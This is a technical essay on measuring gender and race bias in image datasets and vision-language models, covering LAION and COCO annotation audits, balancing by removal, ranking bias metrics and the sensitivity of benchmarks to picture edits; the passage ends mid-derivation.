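LAION-400M pairs about 400 million pictures with their alt text, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach and colleagues downloaded about 91% of the dataset in September 2022. Their software found almost 200 million people who appeared large enough to judge, in 107.5 million pictures, and labelled each person by perceived gender and race.

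| Label | Share of people | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 84 million |
| Women | 35% | 70 million |
| White | 28% | 56 million |
| Black | 7% | 14 million |
| Race unclear | over 50% | over 100 million |

These figures count appearances, so a celebrity in a thousand pictures is counted a thousand times. If women make up 45% of the Black group, as they do of everyone labelled as a man or a woman, Black women appear about 6.4 million times in the dataset. A test with 390 pictures of Black women in each of 20 occupations, enough to reliably detect a gap of 10 points, would need 7,800 pictures, so only about one in 800 of those appearances would have to be suitable.

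Pictures of occupations are plentiful too. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) found 1.83 million pictures for over 150 occupations in LAION-5B, a successor to LAION-400M with more than five billion image-caption pairs. That is an average of about 12,000 per occupation. An occupation with that many pictures would still have about 600 of women even if women appeared in only 5% of them.

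Larger datasets also contain more rare material, and models learn from it. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained one model on 100 billion different pairs and another on 10 billion pairs repeated ten times. In identifying where photographs of homes and household items came from, the first model was right 41.7% of the time and the second 35.9%. Telugu accounts for less than 0.04% of the web, but 0.04% of a dataset of 100 billion pairs is still 40 million pairs.

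A larger corpus solves the shortage for most combinations of occupation, gender and race, but not for the rarest, such as Black women in jobs where almost all the pictures on the web are of men. Suppose an occupation has 12,000 pictures, 5% of them are of women, and 7% of those women are labelled Black. That leaves 42 pictures. If a test compares two groups of that size and accuracy is near one half, any gap under about 21 points could be due to chance.

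### Labels that models supply

Girrbach and colleagues trained classifiers to label 200 million people, too many to label by hand. For gender, they first had three vision-language models label three million cutouts of people as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". All three models gave the same label to roughly three-quarters of the cutouts. The researchers drew 100,000 training and test examples from these, relaxing the agreement rule for "mixed" because the models rarely agreed on that label. The resulting classifier was right on 97.2% of the test examples, but these were mostly easy cases, since the test left out nearly all the cutouts that the models had labelled differently. On the human-labelled PHASE pictures from Conceptual Captions, the classifier was right 95% of the time.

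Race was much harder. The researchers searched the alt text for country names and other terms linked to seven racial or ethnic categories, and sampled a million people for each. They kept a person only if all three models assigned the category that the search term suggested. This kept 33.5% of the people sampled for "Black" but only 2.7%, or 26,809 people, for "Latino". The classifier was therefore trained on "Latino" examples whose appearance was distinctive enough for all three models to label them that way. A tester who relies on its labels will tend to get people who fit a stereotype, and will miss many who don't.

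On a test with equal numbers in every category, 92% of the people whom the classifier labelled Latino had that label in the test data. This would not hold for the whole dataset, where Latino people are much rarer. Let q be a group's share of the people, r the share of its members who get the right label, and f the share of everyone else who get that label by mistake. Then

share of labels that are correct = rq / [ rq + f(1 − q) ]

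The published test results imply that 91% of Latino people are correctly labeled "Latino" (r), and that about 1.1% of people in other groups are also given that label (f). If Latino people were 1% of the people in a dataset and these rates stayed the same, only about 45% of the "Latino" labels would be correct. Most of the errors would come from people in other groups, because there are far more of them.

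To check the classifier, the researchers sampled 648 pictures across its own gender and race labels and had two people label them. Average agreement on race, measured by kappa, was 0.638 between the classifier and a person and 0.654 between the two people, so the classifier did nearly as well as a second person would have. But the sample included only about 80 pictures for each race label, too few to measure the error rate for any one group precisely. Disagreement between people also limits what a better classifier could achieve. The two people disagreed most about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East or Southeast Asian. Agreement on ethnicity in PHASE was lower still, at 0.41, though the two samples are not directly comparable.

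Imperfect labels can still give testers a useful shortlist. Even if only 45% were correct, people would need to check only about 870 candidates to confirm 390 Black women, compared with nearly 17,000 people if they searched Conceptual Captions at random. This may be the largest practical benefit of the LAION annotations, although the race and gender labels for LAION-400M are available only on request, for research. Testers would still miss the people whom the classifier fails to shortlist.

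### Two audits from 2026

Two later audits show how much a dataset's apparent make-up depends on how it is labelled. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled 1,004,277 web addresses from LAION-5B, retrieved 464,161 pictures and found 79,902 usable faces. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) filtered 2.9 billion pairs down to 103.8 million and audited a random sample of about five million.

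| | LAION-400M | LAION-5B | MONET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Person | Face | Whole picture |
| Source of labels | Classifiers trained on three models' agreed answers | Two face-analysis programs | One vision-language model |
| Gender | 42% men, 35% women | 57–61% men by one program, over 70% by the other | Roughly balanced |
| Race or skin tone | 28% White, over half unclear | 50–60% White | Mostly Fitzpatrick 3 and 4 |

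Some of the differences come from how each team counted. The LAION-5B programs assigned a race to every face, while the LAION-400M classifier had an "unclear" option. Among people with a race label in LAION-400M, the White share is at least 56%, in line with LAION-5B. Excluding people whose gender was unclear also raises the share of men in LAION-400M from 42% to about 55%.

The LAION-5B audit gives a margin of sampling error of about half a percentage point, but its two programs differ by roughly ten points or more on gender. Labelling more faces would not resolve that difference. One program's labels show Black women as under-represented relative to the overall shares of women and Black people, while the other's show them as slightly over-represented. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that only human labels or people's descriptions of themselves could separate bias in the data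 from bias in the programs.

MONET's gender balance is encouraging, but it does not show that the web has become more balanced. The model labeled each picture only with its "predominant" gender, so a man in a crowd of women was not counted. It also averaged skin tone across the people in each picture. One person at step 1 and another at step 6 would be recorded as 3.5, so averaging may explain some of the clustering in the middle of the scale. Aubin and colleagues did not check these labels against human judgments.

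MONET's contents differ as well. Aubin and colleagues removed pictures that were small, scored low for visual appeal or came from well-known stock-photo sites. About 13% of the remaining pictures are computer-generated. Any of these differences could have changed the gender balance. Most of MONET's pictures show no people, so its total of 103.8 million pairs also overstates how many a tester can use.

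### What surrounds each group

Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M's alt text for 63 crime-related words. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset, Black people 51% more often, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared with them 22% less often than expected.

These figures describe captions and don't show how the people pictured behaved. A picture captioned with "arrest" may show a suspect, a police officer or a lawyer, and the list includes "battery" and "poaching", which also have innocent meanings. The pattern is still a problem for a balanced test, because if a tester draws equal numbers of pictures of Middle Eastern and White men at random, more of those showing Middle Eastern men will come from news about violence. An analysis of machine-written descriptions of each person found a similar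 pattern. The topics most distinctive of Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military, while those for White men included ice hockey and motor racing.

In the LAION-5B audit, both programs' results also showed women over-represented among younger adults and men among older ones, with the dividing line at 30 for one program and 40 for the other. A test that balances only gender would partly compare younger women with older men.

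LAION-400M's size does help with matching. Matching for surroundings in COCO would have left only about 90 pictures of darker-skinned women. In LAION-400M, a tester could discard 99 of every 100 appearances of Black women to get a close match on age, setting and activity, and still have about 64,000. But matching can remove only the differences that the tester thinks to measure, and background cues are hard to list in full.

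### Pictures that a model has already seen

Developers also train models on the large web datasets. Some versions of CLIP were trained on LAION-400M, and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B. A tester who takes pictures from either dataset may therefore be measuring a model's memory of its training images, a risk that also applies to stock photographs from an image search.

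Testers outside the company that built a model can look for overlaps with its training data only if that data is public. Switching to a newer dataset may not help, because datasets share sources. MONET, for example, includes 46.3 million pictures from LAION. Copies are also hard to recognise. After Aubin and colleagues had removed repeated web addresses and near-exact copies, a program trained to detect copies found another 5.2 million near-duplicates, including cropped and mirrored versions.

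To prevent overlap between training and test data, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues removed the pictures in more than 90 common tests from their training data. Only a model's developer can do this, and only for tests that exist before training begins.

### How far the data predict the model

With so many people labelled, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether a model's gender bias follows the imbalance in its training data. They used words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", mostly from Guilbeault and colleagues' list. For each word, they took the pictures that have it in their captions and show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. They then measured how much more closely CLIP links the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. Their measure is the score s from the word-association test, with pictures as the attribute sets, divided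 by the standard deviation of all the similarities.

Finally, they fitted a straight line through the 2,261 words from that list that appear at least 100 times in the captions. For CLIP, the line accounted for 71% of the variation between words (an R² of 0.71) when the pictures of women and men came from LAION-400M itself, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, measured by the share of women in generated pictures, it accounted for 64% and 63%. Curved lines added only one to three percentage points.

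The finding that data predict 60 to 70% of gender bias is based on how well a straight line fits the relationship between the two. It does not mean that balanced data would remove 60 to 70% of the bias. For example, if women appear in 20%, 50% and 80% of the training pictures for three jobs, and a model generates women 10%, 25% and 40% of the time, the line fits perfectly and R² is 1, even though the model has halved the share of women in every job. Stable Diffusion shows a similar pattern, producing mostly men for many roles that the data show mostly with women.

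A good fit also does not establish what caused the bias. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, but the line predicts its bias from LAION-400M, a similar dataset. Any large sample of the web might have predicted the bias about as well.

Changing the data and retraining gives better evidence of cause. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained over 150 CLIP models on original or rebalanced data, with a billion pairs for each. Balancing reduced, but did not eliminate, the models' tendency to associate pictures unrelated to gender with "man" more than "woman", and their links between gender and occupation. Training on more of the original data did not reduce the general tendency towards "man", and it strengthened the occupational links. In a study using 100 billion pairs, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that dataset size had no effect on either bias.

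Comparisons between data and model also depend on which captions count. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's output, G, with the share in its training pictures, T:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance by 12.6 percentage points on average, but more than half of the training captions mentioned gender and the prompts never did. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, the figure fell to 4.4 points.

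Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. At those rates, if a dataset held 100 women and 300 men working as mechanics, a search for gendered captions would find 68 women and 90 men, so women would appear to be 43% of mechanics instead of 25%. Labels taken from captions can therefore make a male-dominated job look nearly balanced, however large the dataset is.

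Girrbach and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis for race, but the results were inconclusive. The dataset contained 200 million people, but too few pictures of people who were not White had captions containing the social-role words to support an analysis by both race and role.

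## Balancing COCO by removing pictures

A tester who cannot find more pictures of women can balance COCO by removing pictures of men. The tester takes gender labels from the captions, then drops pictures of men at random until the counts match. This is easy because it requires no new labels or pictures. But the remaining pictures are a random sample of COCO's pictures of men, so the men in them still appear outdoors and on sports fields more often than the women do.

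### What removal costs

Smith and colleagues got gender labels for 1,814 of the 5,000 pictures in COCO's 2017 validation set: 1,275 male and 539 female. Balancing them means dropping 736 pictures of men, which leaves 1,078, or 59% of the labelled pictures. This only slightly reduces the precision of a test that compares error rates. When the rates are near one half, the gap between women and men that could be due to chance grows from about 5 percentage points to 6.

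The test removes this few pictures because it balances only gender. In COCO's audited pictures, lighter-skinned men outnumber darker-skinned women by about 23 to 1, so balancing skin colour too would mean removing about 22 of every 23 pictures of lighter-skinned men.

An early balanced subset shows how little removing pictures improves a test of error rates. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested captioning models on two sets of COCO pictures in *Women also Snowboard*. The first set had roughly three pictures of men for every picture of a woman. The second had 500 of each, drawn at random from the first. They counted an error when a model called a woman a man or a man a woman, but not when it wrote "person". An ordinary captioning model made errors on 12.8% of the first set and 19.3% of the second.

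The same model was tested on both sets. On the first set, it got the gender wrong for 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men. The average of these two rates is 19.2%, almost exactly the error rate on the balanced set. Anyone who had both rates could have calculated this without removing any pictures. Reporting the two groups separately reveals the model's failures on women, which an overall error rate from an unbalanced set hides, and keeps all the data.

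Burns and colleagues also trained their own model to favor neither gender when the person in the picture was masked. Its overall error rate barely changed with the mix of pictures (7.0% and 8.1%). It still got gender wrong nearly three times as often for women as for men (13.0% against 4.6%), and it avoided some errors by using gender-neutral words more often.

### Two scores for search results

Removal has more to offer in ranking tests, whose scores depend on who is in the pool. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, defined a common score for these tests, Bias@K. A model ranks the pictures for a neutral query q, such as "a person is cooking". The tester then counts how many of the top K pictures show only men (N_m) and how many show only women (N_f). The score for that query is

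δ(q) = (N_m − N_f) / (N_m + N_f)

or 0 if the top K contains neither. Bias@K is the average of δ over all the queries. Seven men and three women give 0.4. The score keeps its sign to show the direction of the bias, with positive values for men and negative ones for women.

Wang, Liu and Wang made neutral queries from COCO's captions by replacing or deleting the gendered words. CLIP's Bias@10 was 0.21 when it searched 5,000 test pictures and 0.26 when it searched 1,000 at a time. They called this severe gender bias. A score of 0.26 means about 63% of the gendered results showed men, which is presumably the source of the 64% cited in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Wang, Liu and Wang's results table does not include a random ranker, so it does not show what a model with no preference would score.

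MaxSkew@K compares each group's share of the results with an expected share. For a group A,

Skew_A@K = ln( share of A in the top K / expected share of A )

MaxSkew@K is the largest skew of any group, averaged over the queries. Smith and colleagues used each group's share of the pool as its expected share and ignored pictures without a gender label. If men make up half the pool and 16 of the top 25, their skew is ln(0.64 / 0.5), or about 0.25. The score would be the same if 16 of the 25 were women. MaxSkew@K is never negative, because if one group falls below its expected share, another must exceed its own.

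### A random ranker, a gender-blind ranker and CLIP

Smith and colleagues scored three rankers on the validation set, before and after balancing it. The first puts the pictures in random order. The second uses only the captions, counting the words that each picture's captions share with the query and giving rare words more weight (a method called TF-IDF). Before counting, they replaced gendered words in the queries and captions with neutral ones, so "a man sleeping with his cat" became "a person sleeping with their cat". The third is CLIP.

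| Ranker | Bias@10, full | Bias@10, balanced | MaxSkew@25, full | MaxSkew@25, balanced | MaxSkew@100, full | MaxSkew@100, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Word count | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The random ranker's Bias@10 on the full set follows directly from the numbers of men and women in the pool:

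(1,275 − 539) / (1,275 + 539) = 736 / 1,814 ≈ 0.41

The reported score is slightly lower because a search that returns no picture with a gender label counts as 0. About 64% of the pictures have no label, so this happens in about 1% of random top-ten results. It happens in about 10% of random top-five results, which explains why the random ranker's Bias@5 is only 0.37.

By this standard, CLIP's 0.23 is closer to an even split than random choice would be. The word-count ranker scores almost the same, so this does not show that CLIP corrects for the surplus of men. More likely, the score is low because many COCO captions describe scenes without people. A search for giraffes returns few or no gendered pictures, and each search that returns none pulls the average towards zero. A similar effect probably lowered the scores that Wang, Liu and Wang reported. They argue that a fair search should return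 about as many women as men. That is reasonable to ask of a search page, but an unbiased model can fail this test when the pool is uneven.

Balancing brings the random ranker's Bias@10 down to zero, but its MaxSkew@25 stays at 0.14, which is what chance produces. Twenty-five pictures cannot split evenly, so the best possible result is 13 to 12, which scores 0.04. A split of 15 to 10 scores 0.18, and the average over all possible splits, weighted by probability, is 0.144. Among 100 pictures, chance has less effect and the average falls to about 0.07, which also matches the random ranker. A MaxSkew of 0.14 is therefore what an unbiased model would get at K = 25, but twice what it would get at K = 100.

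The word-count ranker scores 0.25 at K = 25 even on balanced data, well above chance, and CLIP scores 0.24. The word-count ranker has no information about what anyone looks like, so its score must come from the captions and the scenes they describe. A search for "a person riding a skateboard" returns skateboarders, and most of COCO's skateboarders are men, even after a tester removes some men at random.

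Smith and colleagues sorted COCO's captions into 20 topics to see how far the share of men varies. The share was 28 points above the dataset's average for skateboarding, 24 above for ball games and 20 above for formal clothes. It was 16 points below average for kitchens and 31 below for street scenes, a topic that included many umbrellas.

Bias@K misses this pattern on balanced data because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a query about skateboards returns 16 men and 9 women, and a query about kitchens returns 9 men and 16 women. Their δ scores are 0.28 and −0.28, so Bias@K, which averages them, is zero. Both queries have a MaxSkew of 0.25, so their average MaxSkew is also 0.25.

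The sign of Bias@K also depends on what the queries are about. On balanced COCO, CLIP scored −0.06, which means about 47% of its results were men. VisoGender's pool was also balanced, but its queries are about occupations, and about 58% of CLIP's results were men.

CLIP's MaxSkew is therefore not evidence that CLIP has a gender bias of its own, since a ranker that cannot recognise gender scores just as high. It does not rule out such a bias either, because a model that matched scenes less closely than the word-count ranker but slightly favoured men within each scene could also score 0.24. To distinguish between these two possibilities, a tester would need pictures of men and women in the same scenes.

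The word-count ranker may also still pick up on gender. Smith and colleagues replaced 14 pairs of gendered words, such as "husband" and "wife", but not "guy" or "mom", so captions that share one of these leftover words would still match each other. A classifier trained on the neutralised captions separated men's pictures from women's with an AUC of 78.0%, perhaps helped by leftover words and words for the setting. Some of the ranker's 0.25 could come from the same words.

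Balancing matters less for MaxSkew@K than for Bias@K, because the formula already accounts for each group's share of the pool. Smith and colleagues also took 3,973 COCO pictures that each show one person, 62.6% of them showing men, and removed enough to leave 2,970 with equal numbers of men and women. MaxSkew@25 changed by no more than 0.01 for any of the five models they compared, which included two versions of CLIP designed to reduce bias.

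### What still reveals gender

Meister and colleagues trained classifiers on altered COCO pictures, and the results show how many cues remain after balancing. Each row of this table gives the result for a classifier that received only part of the information in a picture.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The scene, with the person's exact outline blacked out | 79.6% |
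| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The size and position of the rectangle | 58.0% |
| The picture's average colour | 58.0% |

An AUC of 70.8% means that, given a random picture of a woman and a random picture of a man, the classifier will tell which is which about seven times in ten, even though the person is covered. The size of the covering rectangle is also a clue, because women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%.

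Balancing makes little difference to AUC because each comparison involves one woman and one man, however many of each the dataset contains. Removing men at random leaves a typical sample of men, who differ from the women as much as before. When Meister and colleagues retrained and tested the classifiers on a gender-balanced version of the dataset, the AUC for the scene with the person covered by a rectangle fell by about one point, to 69.4%. They did not repeat the colour test, but the same reasoning applies to it.

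Smith and colleagues got a lower figure, 63.4%, in a similar test with the people blacked out. This is probably because their classifier was weaker, not because the scenes had fewer cues. On whole pictures, it reached only 71.9%, compared with 93.4% for Meister and colleagues' classifier.

### Balancing the objects as well

A tester could try to remove these cues by balancing the objects too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, did this with COCO training pictures. They set a limit α on how unevenly any labelled object could appear with the two genders. For every object y,

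1/α < (pictures of men with y) / (pictures of women with y) < α

With α = 2, for example, neither gender could appear with surfboards twice as often as the other. A program went through the objects one at a time, removing pictures until every object met the limit. Exact balance proved impossible because most pictures contain several objects, so removing a picture to balance the genders for surfboards can unbalance them for dogs. The closest the program got to exact balance was a ratio of 1.08.

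Wang, Zhao and colleagues then trained a model to recognise objects in each version of the data. To measure what they call leakage, they trained other classifiers to guess gender from a picture's true object labels and from the model's predictions. A random guess would be right 50% of the time. F1 measures how accurately the model recognises objects, from 0 to 100.

| Limit (α) | Men | Women | Gender guessed from true labels | Gender guessed from predictions | F1 |
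|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 53.8 |
| 3 | 10,876 | 6,598 | 62.0% | 67.8% | 52.6 |
| 2 | 8,885 | 6,588 | 56.8% | 64.5% | 52.0 |
| About 1 | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 42.9 |

The last step, from a limit of 2 to near-equality, causes by far the largest losses. It removes 60% of the remaining pictures, including more than half of the women, and lowers F1 by nine points. The benefit is a drop of only about one point in the share of correct guesses from the model's predictions. If the validation set lost women at the same rate, about 250 of its 539 would remain, and a test of error rates could miss gaps of up to 9 points.

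In the most balanced version, the true labels reveal almost nothing about gender, but the model's predictions still reveal it 63% of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled things in the pictures. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but has no label for children. If children often appear in the cooking pictures, a model may associate them with cooking. It will then predict cooking too often for women, who appear with children more often than men do across the whole dataset.

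Their main measure, bias amplification, is the gap between the two kinds of guess after they add random errors to the true labels to make them as inaccurate as the model's predictions. The gap was 9.9 points on the original data and 10.4 on the most balanced version, so they conclude that balancing does not meaningfully reduce it. That is correct for the gap, but the predictions themselves did reveal less, with correct guesses from them falling from 70.5% to 63.2%. The gap may also be somewhat too large in every version, because the guesses from predictions used the model's detailed score for each object, while the guesses from true labels used only a yes or no.

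### Balancing several attributes at once

Balancing each object separately can leave combinations of objects unbalanced. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and half of each group includes a dog and half includes a couch. Each object is balanced on its own. But if 50 of the pictures of men include both objects and 50 include neither, while every picture of a woman includes exactly one, you can tell the person's gender in every picture from which objects are present.

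Balancing every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, which makes 2,048 cells when each combination is split between two genders. The balanced validation set has only 1,078 pictures, so at least 970 of the cells would be empty.

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, compared removal with other ways of balancing COCO's training data over 51 objects. They measured bias in two ways. For the first, they masked the people in the test pictures and counted how many times the model guessed "man" for each time it guessed "woman". A model that did not use the setting should score 1. The second is a version of leakage: how much more the model's predictions reveal about gender than the true labels do. Accuracy here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. These are the results for ResNet-50,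 a widely used image classifier:

| Training data | Accuracy | "Man" guesses per "woman" guess | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Some pictures removed | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Some pictures repeated | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| People replaced with generated ones | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Removing pictures made the model much less likely to assume that a masked person was a man, but it hardly weakened the links between gender and objects. For another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, leakage stayed at 18.2. Hirota and colleagues suggest that a smaller and less varied training set makes a model rely more on the remaining cues. Repeating pictures of the rarer kinds reduced leakage more, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

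Burns and colleagues had less success with repetition. They repeated pictures of women until the training set had as many pictures of women as of men, but they didn't balance the objects. Their captioning model still described 33.8% of women as men, compared with 34.1% before. They suggest that links between gender and particular objects, such as umbrellas, remained after the balancing.

The method in the last row of the table avoids the problem of combinations. Hirota and colleagues replaced the people in each picture with a generated man in one version and a generated woman in another, so every scene appears equally often with each. Adding generated people to the original pictures worked less well, because most of the additions were women and the models learned to treat traces of editing as a sign of a woman. When they regenerated one random body part in each test picture, the ratio of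 "man" to "woman" guesses by the ResNet-50 model trained on the mixture fell from 3.7 to 1.5.

Removing or repeating pictures also requires every picture to have a label. COCO's training set has no skin-tone labels, so Hirota and colleagues could not test either method for skin tone.

### Which cues a test should keep

Meister and colleagues argue that differences between pictures of women and men are not necessarily harmful and can reflect historically important distinctions between the groups. They advise developers to decide which of these cues are acceptable for a given purpose and to consult the people affected.

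Meister and colleagues also tested a program, designed by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, that tries to hide every part of a picture that reveals gender while keeping the objects recognisable. When they trained it on COCO, 77% of the pixels it hid were in the background, and it hid about a fifth of the background in all. If the program hid the kitchens, the pictures would be of little use for testing whether a model associates kitchens with women.

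The argument is strongest for cues that people choose as part of how they live and present themselves, such as clothes and hairstyles. It is weaker for the grass that many of the men in COCO stand on. In a test of whether a model treats women doctors differently, grass is a nuisance variable, and the tester should match it across the groups. Hair and clothing have to stay in the pictures because annotators use them to judge perceived gender, and many pictures could not be assigned to a cell without them.

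## Four annotated test sets under small changes to the picture

Balancing COCO by removal leaves men and women in different surroundings, but surroundings distort a bias score only if the model responds to them. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) tested this. They changed the colour, lighting, objects or background in pictures from four widely used test sets, kept the people recognisable, and measured how much the bias scores shifted.

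Hirota and colleagues describe the problem with three variables: gender (G), the other features of a picture (B) and the model's output (O). A bias test is meant to measure G → O, the direct effect of a person's apparent gender. But women and men appear with different objects and in different places (G → B), which may also affect the output (B → O). Comparing the average outputs for women and men therefore mixes the direct effect with the indirect effect through B. They conclude that current scores often reflect this indirect effect instead of gender bias. Their results show that scores depend on more than the person, but the evidence that the indirect effect explains the scores is weaker.

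### What gives gender away

COCO-gender uses the labels from the 2021 audit of COCO, PHASE is the labelled part of Conceptual Captions, and FACET is a set of photographs labelled for occupation and perceived gender. The fourth set, MIAP, comes from Open Images, a dataset of about nine million pictures.

Schumann, Ricco and colleagues created MIAP because the original Open Images labels systematically missed some people (*A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, 2021). Software had proposed labels such as "person" or "woman", other people had confirmed them, and annotators then drew rectangles only for the most specific confirmed labels. If the software proposed "woman" but not "man", the men in the picture got no rectangle. In one wedding photograph only the bride had a rectangle, and in a military photograph a woman in uniform had none.

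When annotators marked everyone in 100,000 of the pictures, they added rectangles to about 30% of them. The number of people labelled "predominantly feminine" rose by 32%, and the number labelled "predominantly masculine" by 21%. The resulting dataset, MIAP, still has 1.7 masculine labels for every feminine one. Hirota and colleagues left out pictures of several people, and in the MIAP pictures they kept, men outnumber women 3.1 to 1.

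To find out which features correlate with gender, they drew equal numbers of women and men from each set and reduced every picture to one feature at a time. For colour they shrank the picture to 8 by 8 pixels, and for lighting they used a similarly coarse grid. For objects they used a list of what detection software found, and for background they blacked out the person. They trained classifiers to predict gender from each feature alone. The table gives the number of pictures before balancing and the percentage of correct predictions, where chance is 50%.

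| | Women | Men | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 1,568 | 3,156 | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 7,009 | 21,776 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 1,459 | 4,501 | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 4,031 | 6,831 | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

Even with equal numbers of women and men, a list of the objects in a picture is enough to guess gender correctly about three times in four on COCO-gender and four times in five on PHASE. All four features predict gender best on PHASE, which fits its many pictures of women posing and men playing sports.

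Objects predict gender much better than the background does, which is odd because the background contains most of the objects. Part of the reason may be that the background classifier learned from only about 2,500 COCO pictures, while the detection software could already recognise objects. The list of objects may also include things people wear or carry, such as ties and handbags, which disappear when the person is blacked out. Hirota and colleagues mention that masking objects sometimes hid facial features, so some of the objects overlapped the person. A tie, like other clothing, is arguably a cue that a test should keep.

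### The changes and the scores

A program made each change at three strengths. It shifted the hue or brightness at random by up to 10, 20 or 30 units on a 255-unit scale. It blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, but never a person. It blurred the background (everything except the person) with a radius of 10, 25 or 40. People who looked at strongly altered pictures still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

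For chat models, the score is the yes-answer gap:

yes-answer gap = share of "yes" answers for pictures of men − share of "yes" answers for pictures of women

The 81 questions cover personality traits, skills and occupations, for example "Is the person in this image selfish?" Nobody can answer such a question from a photograph, so the model may also choose "unsure". If a model answers "yes" for 40% of the men and 45% of the women, the gap (men minus women) is −5 percentage points.

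For five versions of CLIP and similar models, Hirota and colleagues used MaxSkew@1000 on gender-balanced pools, with 182 neutral descriptions such as "A photo of a doctor". They then calculated the relative change for both kinds of score. With M as the score on the original pictures and M′ as the score on the altered ones,

Δ = 100 × | (M − M′) / M |

These are the results for the weakest version of each change, as medians and maxima over all the combinations of model and test set:

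| Change | Chat models, median Δ | Chat models, largest Δ | CLIP variants, median Δ | CLIP variants, largest Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3% | 23% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Lighting | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Objects | 19% | 49% | 13% | 22% |
| Background | 20% | 175% | 13% | 43% |

With the strongest blur, the largest shift for a chat model was 203%. Blurring also changed individual outputs. LLaVA-1.5 switched from "no" to "yes" when asked whether a person could become a salesperson. When another model searched for "a photo of an unkind person", only one picture was in the top ten both before and after a weak blur. Nothing in a photograph shows unkindness, which makes this small overlap less alarming. Many pictures probably match the phrase about equally well, so a tiny change can reorder them.

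### Large percentages of small gaps

The largest relative changes for chat models come from dividing by very small original gaps. All of the original yes-answer gaps lie between −3.7 and 3.8 percentage points. On COCO-gender, a weak blur moved LLaVA-OneVision's gap from −1.13 points to −3.01, a relative change of 166% but an absolute change of only 1.88 points.

Every shift above 100% started from a gap of 1.13 points or less. When the original gap was larger than 2 points, no change to the picture, however strong, moved it by more than 40%. Hirota and colleagues knew that small gaps can produce large percentage shifts, so they excluded gaps smaller than half a point, which removed 5 of the 24 combinations of model and test set. In the other 19, weak blur moved the gap by a median of about 0.4 points, and no change to the picture reversed the gap's direction. They report no confidence intervals,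 so it is hard to tell which of the smaller shifts are larger than chance would produce.

The gaps are small partly because each one averages over all 81 questions, so opposite biases cancel out, as they do in Bias@K. Girrbach, Huang and colleagues devised the questions for *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) and tested each one separately, so biases on different questions could not cancel out. All 22 models they tested treated women and men significantly differently (p < 0.001) on more than 65% of the personality traits.

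Girrbach, Huang and colleagues also tried to keep surroundings out of the test by cropping the MIAP and PHASE pictures to the person and using a separate model to discard any picture that revealed a job. Hirota and colleagues used whole pictures because models usually receive whole pictures in practice. Their results therefore apply to the yes-answer gap on uncropped photographs, and the original version, which used cropped ones, may well be less sensitive.

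The CLIP scores are further from zero, so their relative changes are easier to interpret. The 43% shift came from CLIP's ViT-B/32 version on PHASE, where a weak blur raised MaxSkew from 0.18 to 0.25. That is roughly like going from 60% to 64% of the top 1,000 pictures showing the same gender. But the changes calculated from the published MaxSkew scores are often smaller than the published percentages. The scores give 38% instead of 43% in this case, and about 5% instead of 30% for another model, CoCa, on PHASE. Perhaps the percentages average the sizes of separate changes for different groups of descriptions or random samples, so increases and decreases would not cancel out.

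### Does a shift reveal a spurious correlation?

Hirota and colleagues support their interpretation with a short derivation. The probability that a model gives output o for a person of gender g is

p(o | g) = ∫ p(o | g, b) p(b | g) db

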